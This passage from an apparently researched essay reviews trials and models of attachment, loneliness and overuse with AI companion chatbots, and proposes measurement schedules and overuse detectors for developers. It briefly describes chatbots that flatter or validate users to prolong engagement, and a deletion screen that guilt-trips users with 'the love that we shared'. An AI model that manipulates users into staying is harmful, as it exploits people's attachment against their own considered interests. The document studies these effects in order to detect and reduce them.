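| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, slightly faster with friendly models |
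| Plans to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Asked only before and after the month |

Friendly models lost most of their advantage in engagingness, but only about half of that loss came from people tiring of them. Their scores fell by 0.17 points a session, or about three points over the month. The rest came from the cold models, whose scores rose by 0.19 points a session as people came to like a system that had seemed stiff at first. A three-point drop on a hundred-point scale is a mild disappointment, much smaller than Joan's fall from eight to four.

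Sadness at parting, by contrast, rose by nearly two points a week across all the models. Participants who had talked to friendly models also planned to seek more AI companionship, even after adjusting for their initial plans. A single session had no such effect a month later.

Enjoyment, attachment and plans for future companionship all peaked when the AI's relationship-seeking was moderate, and the most intense levels put some people off.

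Kirk and colleagues also used a measure that didn't rely on self-report. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay, and 44% of participants did it. They had reported much more sadness at parting than those who left at once, 66 points against 36. But many participants also said goodbye to the coldest model, so goodbye rates did not differ on average between the friendly and cold models. Kirk and colleagues suspect that people were curious about how such a formal system would respond.

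### No gain in health

None of this improved people's psychosocial health. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. Compared with cold models, friendly ones changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations (plausible range −0.10 to 0.06) and social health by 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.13). By the threshold of 0.1 suggested for a developer's trial, the emotional result just counts as no important effect, and the social result is undecided because its range extends past 0.1.

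Talking to a friendly model improved how people felt immediately afterwards by about three points more than talking to a cold one, but this benefit faded over the month. The topic mattered more for emotional health than friendliness did. People who spent the month discussing their own lives ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.09 standard deviations) than people who debated policy.

The personal conversations may have been a less useful way to spend the time rather than a harmful one. People who discussed personal matters for a month were no worse off than people who had only one session, while those who debated policy for a month were better off by 0.16 standard deviations. But people weren't randomly assigned to one session or a month of them, and those who sign up for twenty sessions may differ from those who sign up for one. The same problem affects the finding that goodbyes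 were more common after a month (44%) than after a single session (28%).

### Four profiles

Averages can hide a minority who respond differently, so Kirk and colleagues fitted two lines to each person's scores, one for liking and one for sadness at parting. They then sorted people by whether each line rose or fell. An earlier version of the paper gives this split:

| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
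|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The people at the lower left wanted the AI more while liking it less, a pattern the paper calls decoupled dependency. Their share is 23.0% in the current version of the paper.

Liking fell while sadness rose for nearly a quarter of users, but this isn't evidence of widespread decoupling or that those users are becoming dependent. If nobody's feelings changed and scores only varied randomly from day to day, about half of the trend lines would slope up and half down, and a quarter of users would show each combination of rising and falling liking and sadness. The observed split is not pure noise. Liking fell for 42.5% of users and sadness rose for 68.2%, so if the two were independent, 29% would have shown both. The actual figure is lower because liking and sadness tended to move together.

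The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because noise should affect both groups equally. Kirk and colleagues express it as a "number needed to harm", which epidemiologists use for the number of people who must be exposed to something for one more of them to suffer:

*number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (share affected in the exposed group − share affected in the comparison group)*

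The number needed to harm is 23 for friendly models compared with cold ones, meaning that friendliness put about 4 more people in every 100 into the lower-left box. It is 11, or about 9 more people in every 100, for friendly models discussing personal topics compared with cold models discussing policy debates. The earlier version gave 20 and 12. "Harm" is a strong word for this outcome, because a person is counted in the box if one line slopes up and another slopes down, however gently, and the trial did not find that friendliness worsened health.

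### Is sadness at parting a craving?

The weakest part of the trial is its measure of wanting. Sadness that something is over doesn't reliably indicate wanting, since someone may be sad that a holiday has ended without wanting to book another, and a smoker may crave a cigarette without ever feeling sad about the last one. Wanting in the laboratory sense comes in bursts triggered by cues, so a question every Friday about the week's conversations would probably miss it. Plans to seek AI companionship are also closer to considered desire than to craving.

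The timing makes this worse, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the AI for good. The average slope was 1.92 points a week, which is also the slope for someone whose sadness stayed flat for three weeks and then jumped by 6.4 points in the fourth. So the rise could be a reaction to the ending rather than a desire that had been building all month. Sadness still rose more steeply with the friendly models than with the cold ones, even though both groups faced the same ending, but the evidence for that difference is thin (*p* = 0.045).

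The measure of liking isn't ideal either. Something "engaging" can hold people's attention without pleasing them, and people can find an AI likeable without enjoying a particular conversation.

The trial also gave people little chance to overuse the AI. Researchers paid them to talk to it for a few minutes a day, and they couldn't keep talking late into the night. This protected participants, but it means we can learn little from the results about people who use companions heavily by choice. The trial does establish that friendliness quickly makes an AI more appealing, that much of this advantage fades within a month, and that the attachment friendliness produces doesn't fade with it. It is still unclear whether this attachment resembles craving.

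### Does AI company make people lonelier?

Other studies of AI companionship seem to contradict one another, partly because they measure loneliness over different periods. The strongest evidence for AI companions is that they relieve loneliness briefly. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* found that people felt less lonely after talking to a companion, repeatedly over a week.

Relief after each conversation need not lead to a lasting benefit. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* summarises a trial with 296 first-term university students. Some texted a supportive chatbot called Sam every day for two weeks, while others texted a randomly chosen fellow student or wrote a short journal entry. According to PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students felt less bad straight after texting Sam, as they did after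 texting a person. But after two weeks, only those who had texted a person were less lonely. Very few of the students who texted Sam continued once they no longer had to, which is behavioural evidence that they didn't come to want it more over time, at least for this chatbot.

A month of daily personal conversations with an AI may make people lonelier. The French trial by Fréget and colleagues found more loneliness among people who had such conversations. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that those in the AI group rated their conversations as enjoyable. They also spent less time with friends and family. Fréget told Osmonbekov that some conversations might reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, leaving people less inclined to go out or call someone.

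This result matters for anyone who plans to look for decoupling, because a developer who tracked only wanting and liking would miss the problem.

Some smaller trials found no such harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* found no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, though people who saw the chatbot as more human-like reported more effect on their relationships with family and friends. But these trials could easily have missed a small harm that showed up clearly in the French trial. By the sample size formula used earlier, a trial with about 100 people in each group, like the one with students, can reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, while the French trial could detect differences as small as about 0.05.

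The French trial also has a weakness, because participants knew whether they were in the AI group and reported their own loneliness. Some may have felt lonelier because being told to confide in a machine every day made them think about who else they could confide in.

### People who choose to use it more

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or open topics. The first version of the paper reported several differences, including less loneliness in the voice groups. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions. In both versions,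 people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes.

Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so this may not be a dose effect. The analysis adjusts for how lonely they were at the start, but someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both talk to ChatGPT for longer and finish the month lonelier. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the trial had no group without AI. It therefore can't show whether using ChatGPT made people lonelier than they would otherwise have been.

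Longer studies can examine whether loneliness comes before chatbot use or after it. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year, surveying them four times about their ordinary chatbot use (Association for Psychological Science, *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*). The results depended on the measure. When they used a single question about emotional isolation, increases in social chatbot use predicted later increases in loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling disconnected predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not significantly predict feeling less connected. Folk and Dunn call the analysis exploratory and urge caution.

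Lonely people may turn to chatbots and then become a little lonelier. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found positive associations in both directions.

The evidence from people who use AI companions by choice also looks unfavourable, though it is weaker than headlines suggest. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) used data from more than 1,000 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, to examine how well-being varied with intensity of chatbot use, self-disclosure and social support. PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026) reports that people with small social networks who sought companionship on Character.AI had lower well-being, but their well-being may already have been lower before they started using it.

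In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and to use them more for companionship. Those who were more engaged at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and those who spent less time with people had lower well-being.

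Zhang and colleagues propose that chatbots displace human company, and the result fits that idea, but the effect is tiny. The link between engagement and time with people was −0.17, and the link between time with people and well-being was about 0.14. Multiplying them gives about −0.02, so someone one standard deviation more engaged than average would have well-being about 0.02 standard deviations lower by this route. The team measured later engagement, time with people and later well-being in the same survey, so this pattern would also appear if people became unhappy, stopped going out and then turned to a chatbot. And nearly two-thirds of the original participants didn't return.

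The evidence that AI use relieves loneliness briefly is much stronger than the evidence that the relief lasts. The French trial is the best evidence of harm over weeks, and the ChatGPT trial, in which people became slightly less lonely without AI, also suggests harm. Neither trial is evidence of wanting without liking.

### Asking people whether they are dependent

Researchers also ask users about dependence directly, with many questionnaires adapted from older ones about the internet, smartphones or social media. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* points out that newer questionnaires may mix emotional dependence with functional dependence, which is relying on a tool to get things done. A translator who can't work during an outage and a man who can't sleep without saying goodnight to his AI companion could give similar answers to a question about needing AI.

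*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) compared such questionnaires with people's own judgments. The study surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, 74 of whom agreed that they were dependent. Yet these 74 mostly disagreed with the statements in the dependence scales. Their typical response to a statement about not being able to bear losing access was the lowest possible, the same as everyone else's.

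The young adults described dependence differently, as turning to AI first for nearly everything, handing over their learning and decisions, and feeling their own abilities weaken. One said they had "completely depended" on AI to get through a maths class. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. Those who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the rest, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly.

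Their self-diagnoses may be wrong and the scales right. People use "dependent" and "addicted" loosely, and many who say they depend on their car have no problem with it. But a developer who used only the existing scales would have concluded that almost none of these 74 people had anything to worry about, even though some said they were losing skills they valued.

### The dispute over addiction

Some researchers think chatbot addiction already exists. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes research that found addictive patterns of use affecting people's daily lives, and suggests that one cause is that chatbots instantly grant almost any request. Treuer and Incze's *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) argues that intensive chatbot use fits a behavioural addiction framework and may, in rare cases, contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people.

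Some users' reactions to AI companions look like withdrawal. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* recounts how users on a forum described grief, anger and distress when the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* cites a survey of 123 Replika users in which people who rated the relationship more highly reported more signs of dependence, including withdrawal symptoms. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that were probably by teenagers or relevant to them. The posts described comfort and a safe place to rehearse relationships, but also disrupted schoolwork and attachments that users struggled to control. Some users felt guilt or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

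*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in which a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined what 12 studies of social robots and chatbots had really measured. Attachment in the strict sense means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, drawing on them for the confidence to explore, and suffering when separated. Problematic use means losing control, neglecting other priorities, or continuing despite real harm. The team concluded that the studies did not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

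The review covers work only up to 2025 and isn't presented as exhaustive. Its selection of studies had to be reconstructed because the original search records were lost. Finding too little evidence in 12 studies also doesn't rule out chatbot addiction.

Much of the disagreement is about how to interpret distress. People grieve lost friends without having been addicted to them, so the distress of Replika's users fits either view. Failed attempts to cut down, or continued use that leads to someone losing a job, would be much better evidence of addiction. Some users describe such things, so a few serious cases probably exist. But people who post about a chatbot ruining their schoolwork are not a random sample, and their posts can't show how common the problem is or whether it is a disorder in its own right. Kirk and colleagues also note that larger doses of a drug usually produce more dependence,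 whereas the highest level of friendliness in their trial provoked resistance.

A developer doesn't have to settle this dispute, because someone can overuse a product without having any disorder.

### A schedule for a developer

A developer can improve on the British trial mainly by asking people, at moments when they aren't using the chatbot, how strongly they feel drawn to it. The schedule below runs for 12 weeks with adult volunteers. At the start, the developer randomly assigns them to one of two versions of the chatbot, such as the current one and a less friendly one. All ratings run from 0 to 100.

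| When | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after two random conversations a week | How much did you enjoy that? | Liking |
| At two random times a week, away from the chatbot | How strongly do you feel pulled to open the chatbot now? | Wanting |
| Just after the question about the pull | How much would you enjoy a conversation now? | Expected enjoyment |
| Sunday afternoon | How much would you like to use it next week? | Considered desire |
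| Sunday afternoon | How useful was it this week? | Usefulness |
| At the start and every four weeks | A standard loneliness scale, and hours spent with other people | Felt well-being and social contact |

The question about expected enjoyment addresses Pool's concern about expected pleasantness. If wanting stays strong while expected enjoyment falls, expected pleasantness can't explain it. The question about usefulness is included because someone may enjoy a language tutor less each week but have good reasons to want it more.

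Asking people how strongly they feel drawn to the chatbot may remind them to open it. The developer should therefore leave a random group out of the questionnaires and check whether its members use the chatbot less. Everyone should keep their access when the study ends, and be told so at the start, so that sadness about losing it doesn't distort the last few answers.

For each person, the developer fits a line to each set of ratings and calculates

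*decoupling score = weekly change in wanting − weekly change in liking*

after dividing each rating by its spread across people at the start. A high score isn't enough by itself, because it can also come from liking that falls quickly while wanting falls slowly, as might happen when a novelty wears off. The developer should report decoupling only if all of these hold:

1. In the version under test, average wanting holds steady or rises while liking falls, or wanting rises while liking stays level.
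2. The average decoupling score is higher than in the comparison version, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.
3. The difference remains after allowing for changes in expected enjoyment and usefulness.

Comparing average scores also needs far fewer participants than comparing how many people fit a profile. If about a quarter of users fit a profile, detecting a rise of 4.3 percentage points in that share takes nearly 1,600 people in each group. Kirk and colleagues found differences of at least 0.44 standard deviations in a similar score under companionship conditions, and detecting a difference of that size would take about 80 people in each group.

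One pair of lines is too little evidence to diagnose an individual. A safer check is to fit separate lines to the first and last six weeks and flag a person only if wanting rises and liking falls in both periods. By chance alone, about one person in four would show that pattern in a given period, but only about one in sixteen would show it in both. Joan's ratings of eight, seven, five and four are consistent with falling liking. To find out whether her wanting is rising, someone would have to ask her at random moments in the day, with her phone in another room, how strongly she feels pulled to open the chatbot.

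## Looking for signs of overuse in usage data

A company can question a few thousand volunteers at random moments of the day. For everyone else, it has logs of when they opened the chatbot, how long they used it and what they typed. Logs can help distinguish Joan from the neighbour who loves the same chatbot, but only with extra assumptions, and session length alone is almost no help.

### Two reasons for a long session

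In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan explain why with a model of someone looking through a feed of posts or videos. The model divides the user into two parts. The considered part knows what the user really wants and decides whether to open the app. The impulsive part reacts only to the latest item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes on to the next one without deciding to.

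After each item, the considered part still has use for more with probability *q*. Until it is done, each item is worth *v* on average, and afterwards items are worth nothing. Every item costs *W* in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. The impulsive part carries the user on to another item with probability *p*, and only when it loses interest can the considered part end the session. A session therefore consists of a stretch that the user wanted and an overrun:

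*items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)*

*net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)*

Suppose each item is worth 2 and costs 1:

| | *q* | *p* | Items wanted | Items used | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Stronger impulse | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10 | 19 | 1 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 0.95 | 0.5 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Even stronger impulse | 0.9 | 0.92 | 10 | 0 | 0, because the user quits |

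If a company changes its product and sessions grow from 11 items to about 20, the user's benefit may have doubled or almost disappeared, with much the same session lengths either way.

The user in the last row quits because a visit would now have a net value of −1.5. This happens once *p* passes 10/11, or about 0.91. Just below that point, sessions average nearly 20 items and have almost no net value. A company that kept strengthening the impulse would see engagement climb until the user left without warning. Kleinberg and colleagues note that the people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

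Eliminating every overrun can make a chatbot worse for the user. Suppose a funnier history chatbot is both harder to leave and more rewarding, so that *v* is 2 + *p*, with *q* still at 0.9. The user does best when *p* is about 0.68. Sessions then run two items longer than the user wanted, but they are worth 14.7, compared with 10 if there were no impulse.

Sessions can also grow for a bad reason other than impulse. If an assistant spreads its help over more messages, *q* might rise to 0.95 while *v* falls to 1.4. The session then lasts 21 items and is worth 7, less than at the starting point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either harder to stop using than the best content, or it takes longer and delivers less value per item.

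### Looking beyond session length

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest measuring how many people use a system as well as how long they stay. Suppose two users are alike except that one is busier and values the time each item takes at 1, while the other values it at 0.5. When *p* rises from 0.9 to 0.92, the busier user quits and the other stays. The average session among active users rises from 19 items to 21.5, which would look like an improvement to a company that tracked only active users, but total use falls by more than 40%.

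It could also ask people how long they want to spend and compare their answers with what they do. In the table, the overrun is one item in the first row and nine in the second, which is enough to work out *p*. This assumes that people know how much they want and report it honestly. Pauses provide similar evidence, because they make little difference to someone who still has use for more but give someone continuing only on impulse a chance to leave. If many people leave at a pause, the impulse is probably strong, unless the pause itself irritated them into leaving. Voluntary time limits, like those in the 2020 social media experiment, also help to reveal a self-control problem.

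### Inferring value from returns

Kleinberg's user always thinks before opening the app. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, relax that assumption and still try to infer value from when people come back. The team, from Meta, reasons that a worthless but gripping session may bring someone back tomorrow, while a valuable one will still be bringing them back in three weeks. In their model, the rate at which a person returns is a base rate plus a contribution from every past session:

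*a<sub>1</sub>b<sub>1</sub>e<sup>−b<sub>1</sub>t</sup> + a<sub>2</sub>b<sub>2</sub>e<sup>−b<sub>2</sub>t</sup>*

Here *t* is the time since that session. On average, the session's impulsive appeal will trigger *a<sub>1</sub>* further sessions, and its value will trigger *a<sub>2</sub>*. These effects fade at the rates *b<sub>1</sub>* and *b<sub>2</sub>*, and the crucial assumption is that impulse fades faster, so *b<sub>1</sub>* is larger than *b<sub>2</sub>*. The company also needs a description of what each session contained. It can then estimate which content appeals to each person's impulsive side and which has lasting value.

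Agarwal and colleagues prove that the two effects can be separated under fairly mild conditions. In simulations, recommendations based on the estimated value did as well as possible, while those based on engagement produced only about half as much value when impulse and value conflicted even slightly. But the simulated users were programmed to behave as the model assumes people do, so the simulations don't show whether real people behave that way.

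Some evidence from real feeds supports the assumption. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms and on published and leaked results. When YouTube showed fewer videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was 0.5% lower after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality controls, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. These users were more active after a month but less active after two years. On these platforms, low-quality content held people for a while and then put them off, so a two-week test would have favoured the wrong version both times.

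### When craving brings people back

The method fails if craving lasts. Return times alone can't show that the slow-fading effect is value. Agarwal and colleagues call it value because they assume that impulse fades quickly, and they state that they don't model long-term addictive behaviour. If Joan's pull towards the chatbot lasted as drug cravings can, the method would treat it as lasting value and recommend more of the same.

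Companions are the most worrying case. In the British trial, users' sadness at parting rose over the month even as friendly models lost much of their extra appeal. A user may return to a companion every evening for a year because they enjoy it, because they feel guilty about leaving it alone, or because they can't settle without saying goodnight, and the usage data could look the same in each case.

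Counting only returns that didn't follow a notification removes one source of error, since someone who taps a notification may not have decided to start a session. But the usual hour for chatting can also prompt someone to open the app without deciding to, and Joan's log would record only that she opened it at eleven.

Return visits can also understate value. An engineer who gets a complete answer has no reason to come back that day. If the widower's companion encouraged him to join a choir, he might use it less, and the company would count that as a loss even though the companion had helped him. Return visits are better evidence of value for a news feed, which people can find useful every day, than for a tool meant to solve a problem.

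### Comparing choices with ratings

Another approach is to use the difference between what people choose and what they say about it afterwards. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item two scores for each user. Its enrichment, *u*, is what the user gets from it, and its temptation, *v*, is its immediate appeal. Both affect choices and ratings, but with different weights:

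*choice score = λ<sub>C</sub>u + (1 − λ<sub>C</sub>)v*

*rating score = λ<sub>F</sub>u + (1 − λ<sub>F</sub>)v*

The method assumes that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it (*λ<sub>F</sub>* > *λ<sub>C</sub>*). Suppose the weight on enrichment is 0.8 in ratings and 0.4 in choices. A role-play with a choice score of 7 and a rating score of 4 then has an enrichment of 2.5 and a temptation of 10. A language lesson with a choice score of 4 and a rating score of 7 has an enrichment of 8.5 and a temptation of 1. If the two weights were equal, choices and ratings would carry the same information, and nobody could separate enrichment from temptation.

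Real companies don't know the weights and have to estimate them. Anwar and colleagues tested their approach in simulations and on a well-known set of film ratings, where it did better than methods that ignored temptation. But film ratings aren't usually distorted by a wish to spare feelings. A user who is attached to an AI companion, or has just been flattered by it, may rate it highly for the same reason that they keep opening it.

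The model also includes what people would otherwise be doing. One of its designers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched after four months, and finally watched it on a 15-hour flight. The film was no more enriching on the plane, but there were fewer alternatives. Similarly, an hour with a chatbot may be better than an hour of scrolling through videos but much worse than an hour of revising for an exam, and usage logs don't record what the hour replaced.

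### Asking about a reply or a session

Short surveys avoid some of this guesswork. A company can ask a random sample of users whether a particular item was worth their time, or how they feel about the session they just finished. Random sampling matters because people who press feedback buttons without being asked may differ from other users.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the relationship between session length and satisfaction can reveal more than average satisfaction does. At the starting point in the table, each extra item adds nearly 1 to the value of a session. With the stronger impulse, a session is worth 1 on average whether it lasts five items or fifty. If satisfaction rises with length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but hard to stop using. This assumes that the survey measures users' considered judgment of value, which a person still absorbed in the conversation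 may not be able to give.

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about single items. Since few people answer, companies train models to predict everyone else's answers, but one platform reported that the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically only about 0.2. The wording of the question also makes a large difference. Participants found that "worth your time" was too easy a standard to separate good items from very good ones, because most people chose 4 or 5 out of 5.

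Surveys about someone's life as a whole come closer to measuring welfare, but their results change very little when a feed changes. Effects on well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. Detecting an effect of 0.05 takes about 6,300 people in each group, by the formula used for the developer's trial, so if a company runs a smaller test and finds no change in well-being, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

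Companies can also look at how people use controls such as a "see less of this" button, on the assumption that people press them after some thought. Most platforms find that only a few per cent of users use them, and a company learns even less from the users who don't. In an internal Meta test, 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

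### From a feed to a conversation

Most of these methods were built for feeds and need to be adapted for chatbots. Thousands of people see the same video, so a company can pool their ratings. A chatbot writes each reply for one person in one conversation, so there is no fixed catalogue of items to score, and the same sentence may help one user and mislead another.

The value of a reply also depends on the other replies in the session. In Kleinberg's model, items are independent draws, but a programmer may get nothing useful from 40 messages and then get working code from the 41st. And if the programmer leaves an agent working overnight, the length of the session doesn't show how much of the programmer's time it took.

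Typing may give users more chances than scrolling does to act on their considered preferences. In an extension of their model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that having to choose the next item interrupts an impulse, but that previews of the options can start a new one. A tempting question at the end of a chatbot's reply could have the same effect as a preview. Chatbots also lack natural stopping points, such as the end of a chapter or an empty inbox.

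*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) applies the two-part model of the user to systems that adapt to each person, including chatbots. The considered part decides whether to engage, and the impulsive part determines for how long. A long session suits a student using a tutoring mode, while an engineer who wants a quick answer would prefer a short one. A therapy chatbot that mostly validates its users may keep them talking longer while delaying their progress. So a company can't interpret the length of a session without knowing what the user wanted from it.

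In Shirali's model, users can teach the system what they want by refusing tempting content, but only if they look far enough ahead to accept a worse session now. Otherwise, the system shapes their behaviour instead. Teaching the system becomes much easier if users can send a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click with no immediate benefit. The user's considered side can then show that it doesn't want the tempting content without having to refuse it. This result is theoretical and assumes that a system designed to maximise engagement will still respond to the signal.

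### Traces of lost control

One advantage of conversations over feeds as evidence is that people sometimes state their intentions in them. If a user types that they are only staying ten minutes and is still there an hour later, the log records both the plan and how long the user actually stayed.

Accounts from people who describe themselves as addicted suggest other signs. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted 334 Reddit entries by what people were doing. In the largest group, with 125 entries, people were absorbed in invented worlds and characters. Another 86 described attachment to a chatbot as a friend or partner, and 13 described compulsively asking a chatbot questions. Many of the rest couldn't be classified.

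These groups would probably show different patterns in usage data. Some role-players posted screenshots of many parallel conversations with versions of one character, while someone in love with a companion might keep a single conversation going for months. The question-askers sometimes told themselves they were being productive, and their logs might look like those of a busy student, so a detector trained on affectionate messages would miss them.

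Of the entries, 197 mentioned symptoms. The most common symptom, in 55% of these, was that the chatbot dominated the person's thoughts and behaviour. Usage data doesn't record thoughts, so a company would miss much of this. Conflict with other activities appeared in 32% and failed attempts to cut down in 23%. Failed attempts are easier to observe. For example, one person repeatedly deleted and re-downloaded the app. Another reinstalled one in a doctor's waiting room, used it for 25 minutes, felt guilty and removed it.

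| Sign | What a company could count | Innocent explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Overrunning a stated plan | Sessions that continue well past a time the user mentioned or set | The conversation turned out to be useful |
| Failed attempts to stop | Limits that the user sets by day and overrides at night, or repeated goodbyes followed by more messages | The limit was too strict, or the user remembered another question |
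| Deleting and reinstalling | Several cycles within a few weeks, or account deletions abandoned at the last step | A new phone, a lack of storage or a worry about privacy |
| Use displacing sleep | Sessions that move later than the user's own normal hours, followed by an early start | Shift work, travel or a new baby |

Each sign is more convincing when it recurs. A single deletion may just mean that the user quit successfully. Of 28 entries about breaking the habit, often by deleting the app or account, 13 were from people who found it helpful and 15 from people who didn't. An abandoned deletion is also hard to interpret, because the user may have been responding to the deletion screen. Character.AI's screen warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

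Frequency may be a better sign than duration, as it was of feeling dependent in Milton and colleagues' survey of young adults.

None of these signs has been tested as a diagnostic tool. Shen and colleagues studied people who said they had a problem, so their data can't show how often users without one stay up late or reinstall an app. To find out, a company would have to survey a random sample of users and compare their answers with their logs. According to MIT Media Lab, researchers at OpenAI and MIT have linked ChatGPT users' survey answers to features of their conversations in this way. The lab's *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* reports that people who used ChatGPT the most tended to have more emotional chats with it, and that some of these chats contained pet names or turned to whether an AI can be conscious. These too are only associations.

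### Most warnings would be false

When a problem is rare, even a good detector will mostly flag people who don't have it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of users in a given week "indicate potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment to ChatGPT" (quoted in Platformer). With more than 800 million weekly users at the time, that came to about 1.2 million people.

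Suppose a company builds a detector for such attachment. It has a sensitivity of 80%, so it catches 80% of the people who show the signs, and a specificity of 99%, so it correctly leaves alone 99% of those who don't. Among a million users:

| | Show the signs | Don't show them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,200 | 9,985 | 11,185 |
| Not flagged | 300 | 988,515 | 988,815 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

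Only about 11% of the flags are correct. Raising the specificity to 99.9% would make about 55% correct, and reaching 90% would require a specificity of nearly 99.99%. A detector based on late-night use and app reinstalls is unlikely to come close to that specificity.

The same detector's flags would be correct much more often where the signs are more common. If 5% of a companion app's users showed them, about 81% of the flags would be correct. A company therefore can't apply an accuracy figure from one product to another.

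OpenAI's 0.15% is uncertain for the same reason. If the method behind it wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, those errors would account for about two-thirds of the total. According to EMARKETER's *New mental health safeguards for ChatGPT are working, OpenAI says*, OpenAI cautioned that the relevant conversations are rare and hard to detect and measure. The figure also measures attachment rather than overuse. People can be attached to ChatGPT without using it more than they would choose to, and someone who can't stop asking it questions may feel no affection for it.

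### What to do with a flag

To find those 1,200 people, the company would have to screen a million users and would wrongly give nearly 10,000 of them a sensitive label. To look for attachment, it would have to analyse what people write, which may include details of their health, marriages and sexual fantasies. It could look for lost sleep using only the times of their messages, though even those can reveal a night shift or an illness. A list of lonely, attached users would also be valuable to anyone who wanted to sell them something.

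A company that screens individuals should therefore ask their permission first, use timestamps instead of messages where it can, and delete the scores soon afterwards. It should keep the scores away from its advertising and subscription teams. If the user's phone can calculate the score, the company doesn't need to hold it.

The response to a flag should do little harm to the nine in ten flagged people who didn't need it. One such response is to ask them privately whether they are happy with their use. Locking their accounts, contacting their families or quietly making the chatbot colder would do too much harm. A programmer who works until dawn on purpose should be able to answer the question once and not be asked again.

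Asking flagged users whether they have a problem can also raise the share of flags that are correct. If 80% of the correctly flagged users say yes, and 10% of the wrongly flagged users do, 960 correct flags and about 1,000 wrong ones remain, so nearly half are correct. This works only if the answers add new information. Requiring a second sign from the usage log may not add any, because a nurse on night shifts could be flagged for both late use and unusual hours.

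The original detector may be good enough, however, for comparing versions of a product. Suppose a company randomly assigns a million people to each of two versions, and the share showing signs of attachment is 0.15% with one and 0.30% with the other. The detector would flag 11,185 people in the first group and 12,370 in the second, a difference far too large to be chance. Most of the flags would still be wrong, but the errors would be almost equally common in both groups and largely cancel out. The company wouldn't need to identify any of the flagged people, but it would have to check that the new version hadn't changed how often the detector makes mistakes, for instance by making ordinary users sound more affectionate.

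## Checking whether training and product tests reward overuse

Before a company compares two finished versions of a chatbot, it has already made many smaller decisions about which replies to encourage. It can keep Joan up at midnight without anyone there wanting to, by training the chatbot on ratings that people give before the harm appears and then releasing whichever version brings the most people back.

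### How ratings shape a chatbot

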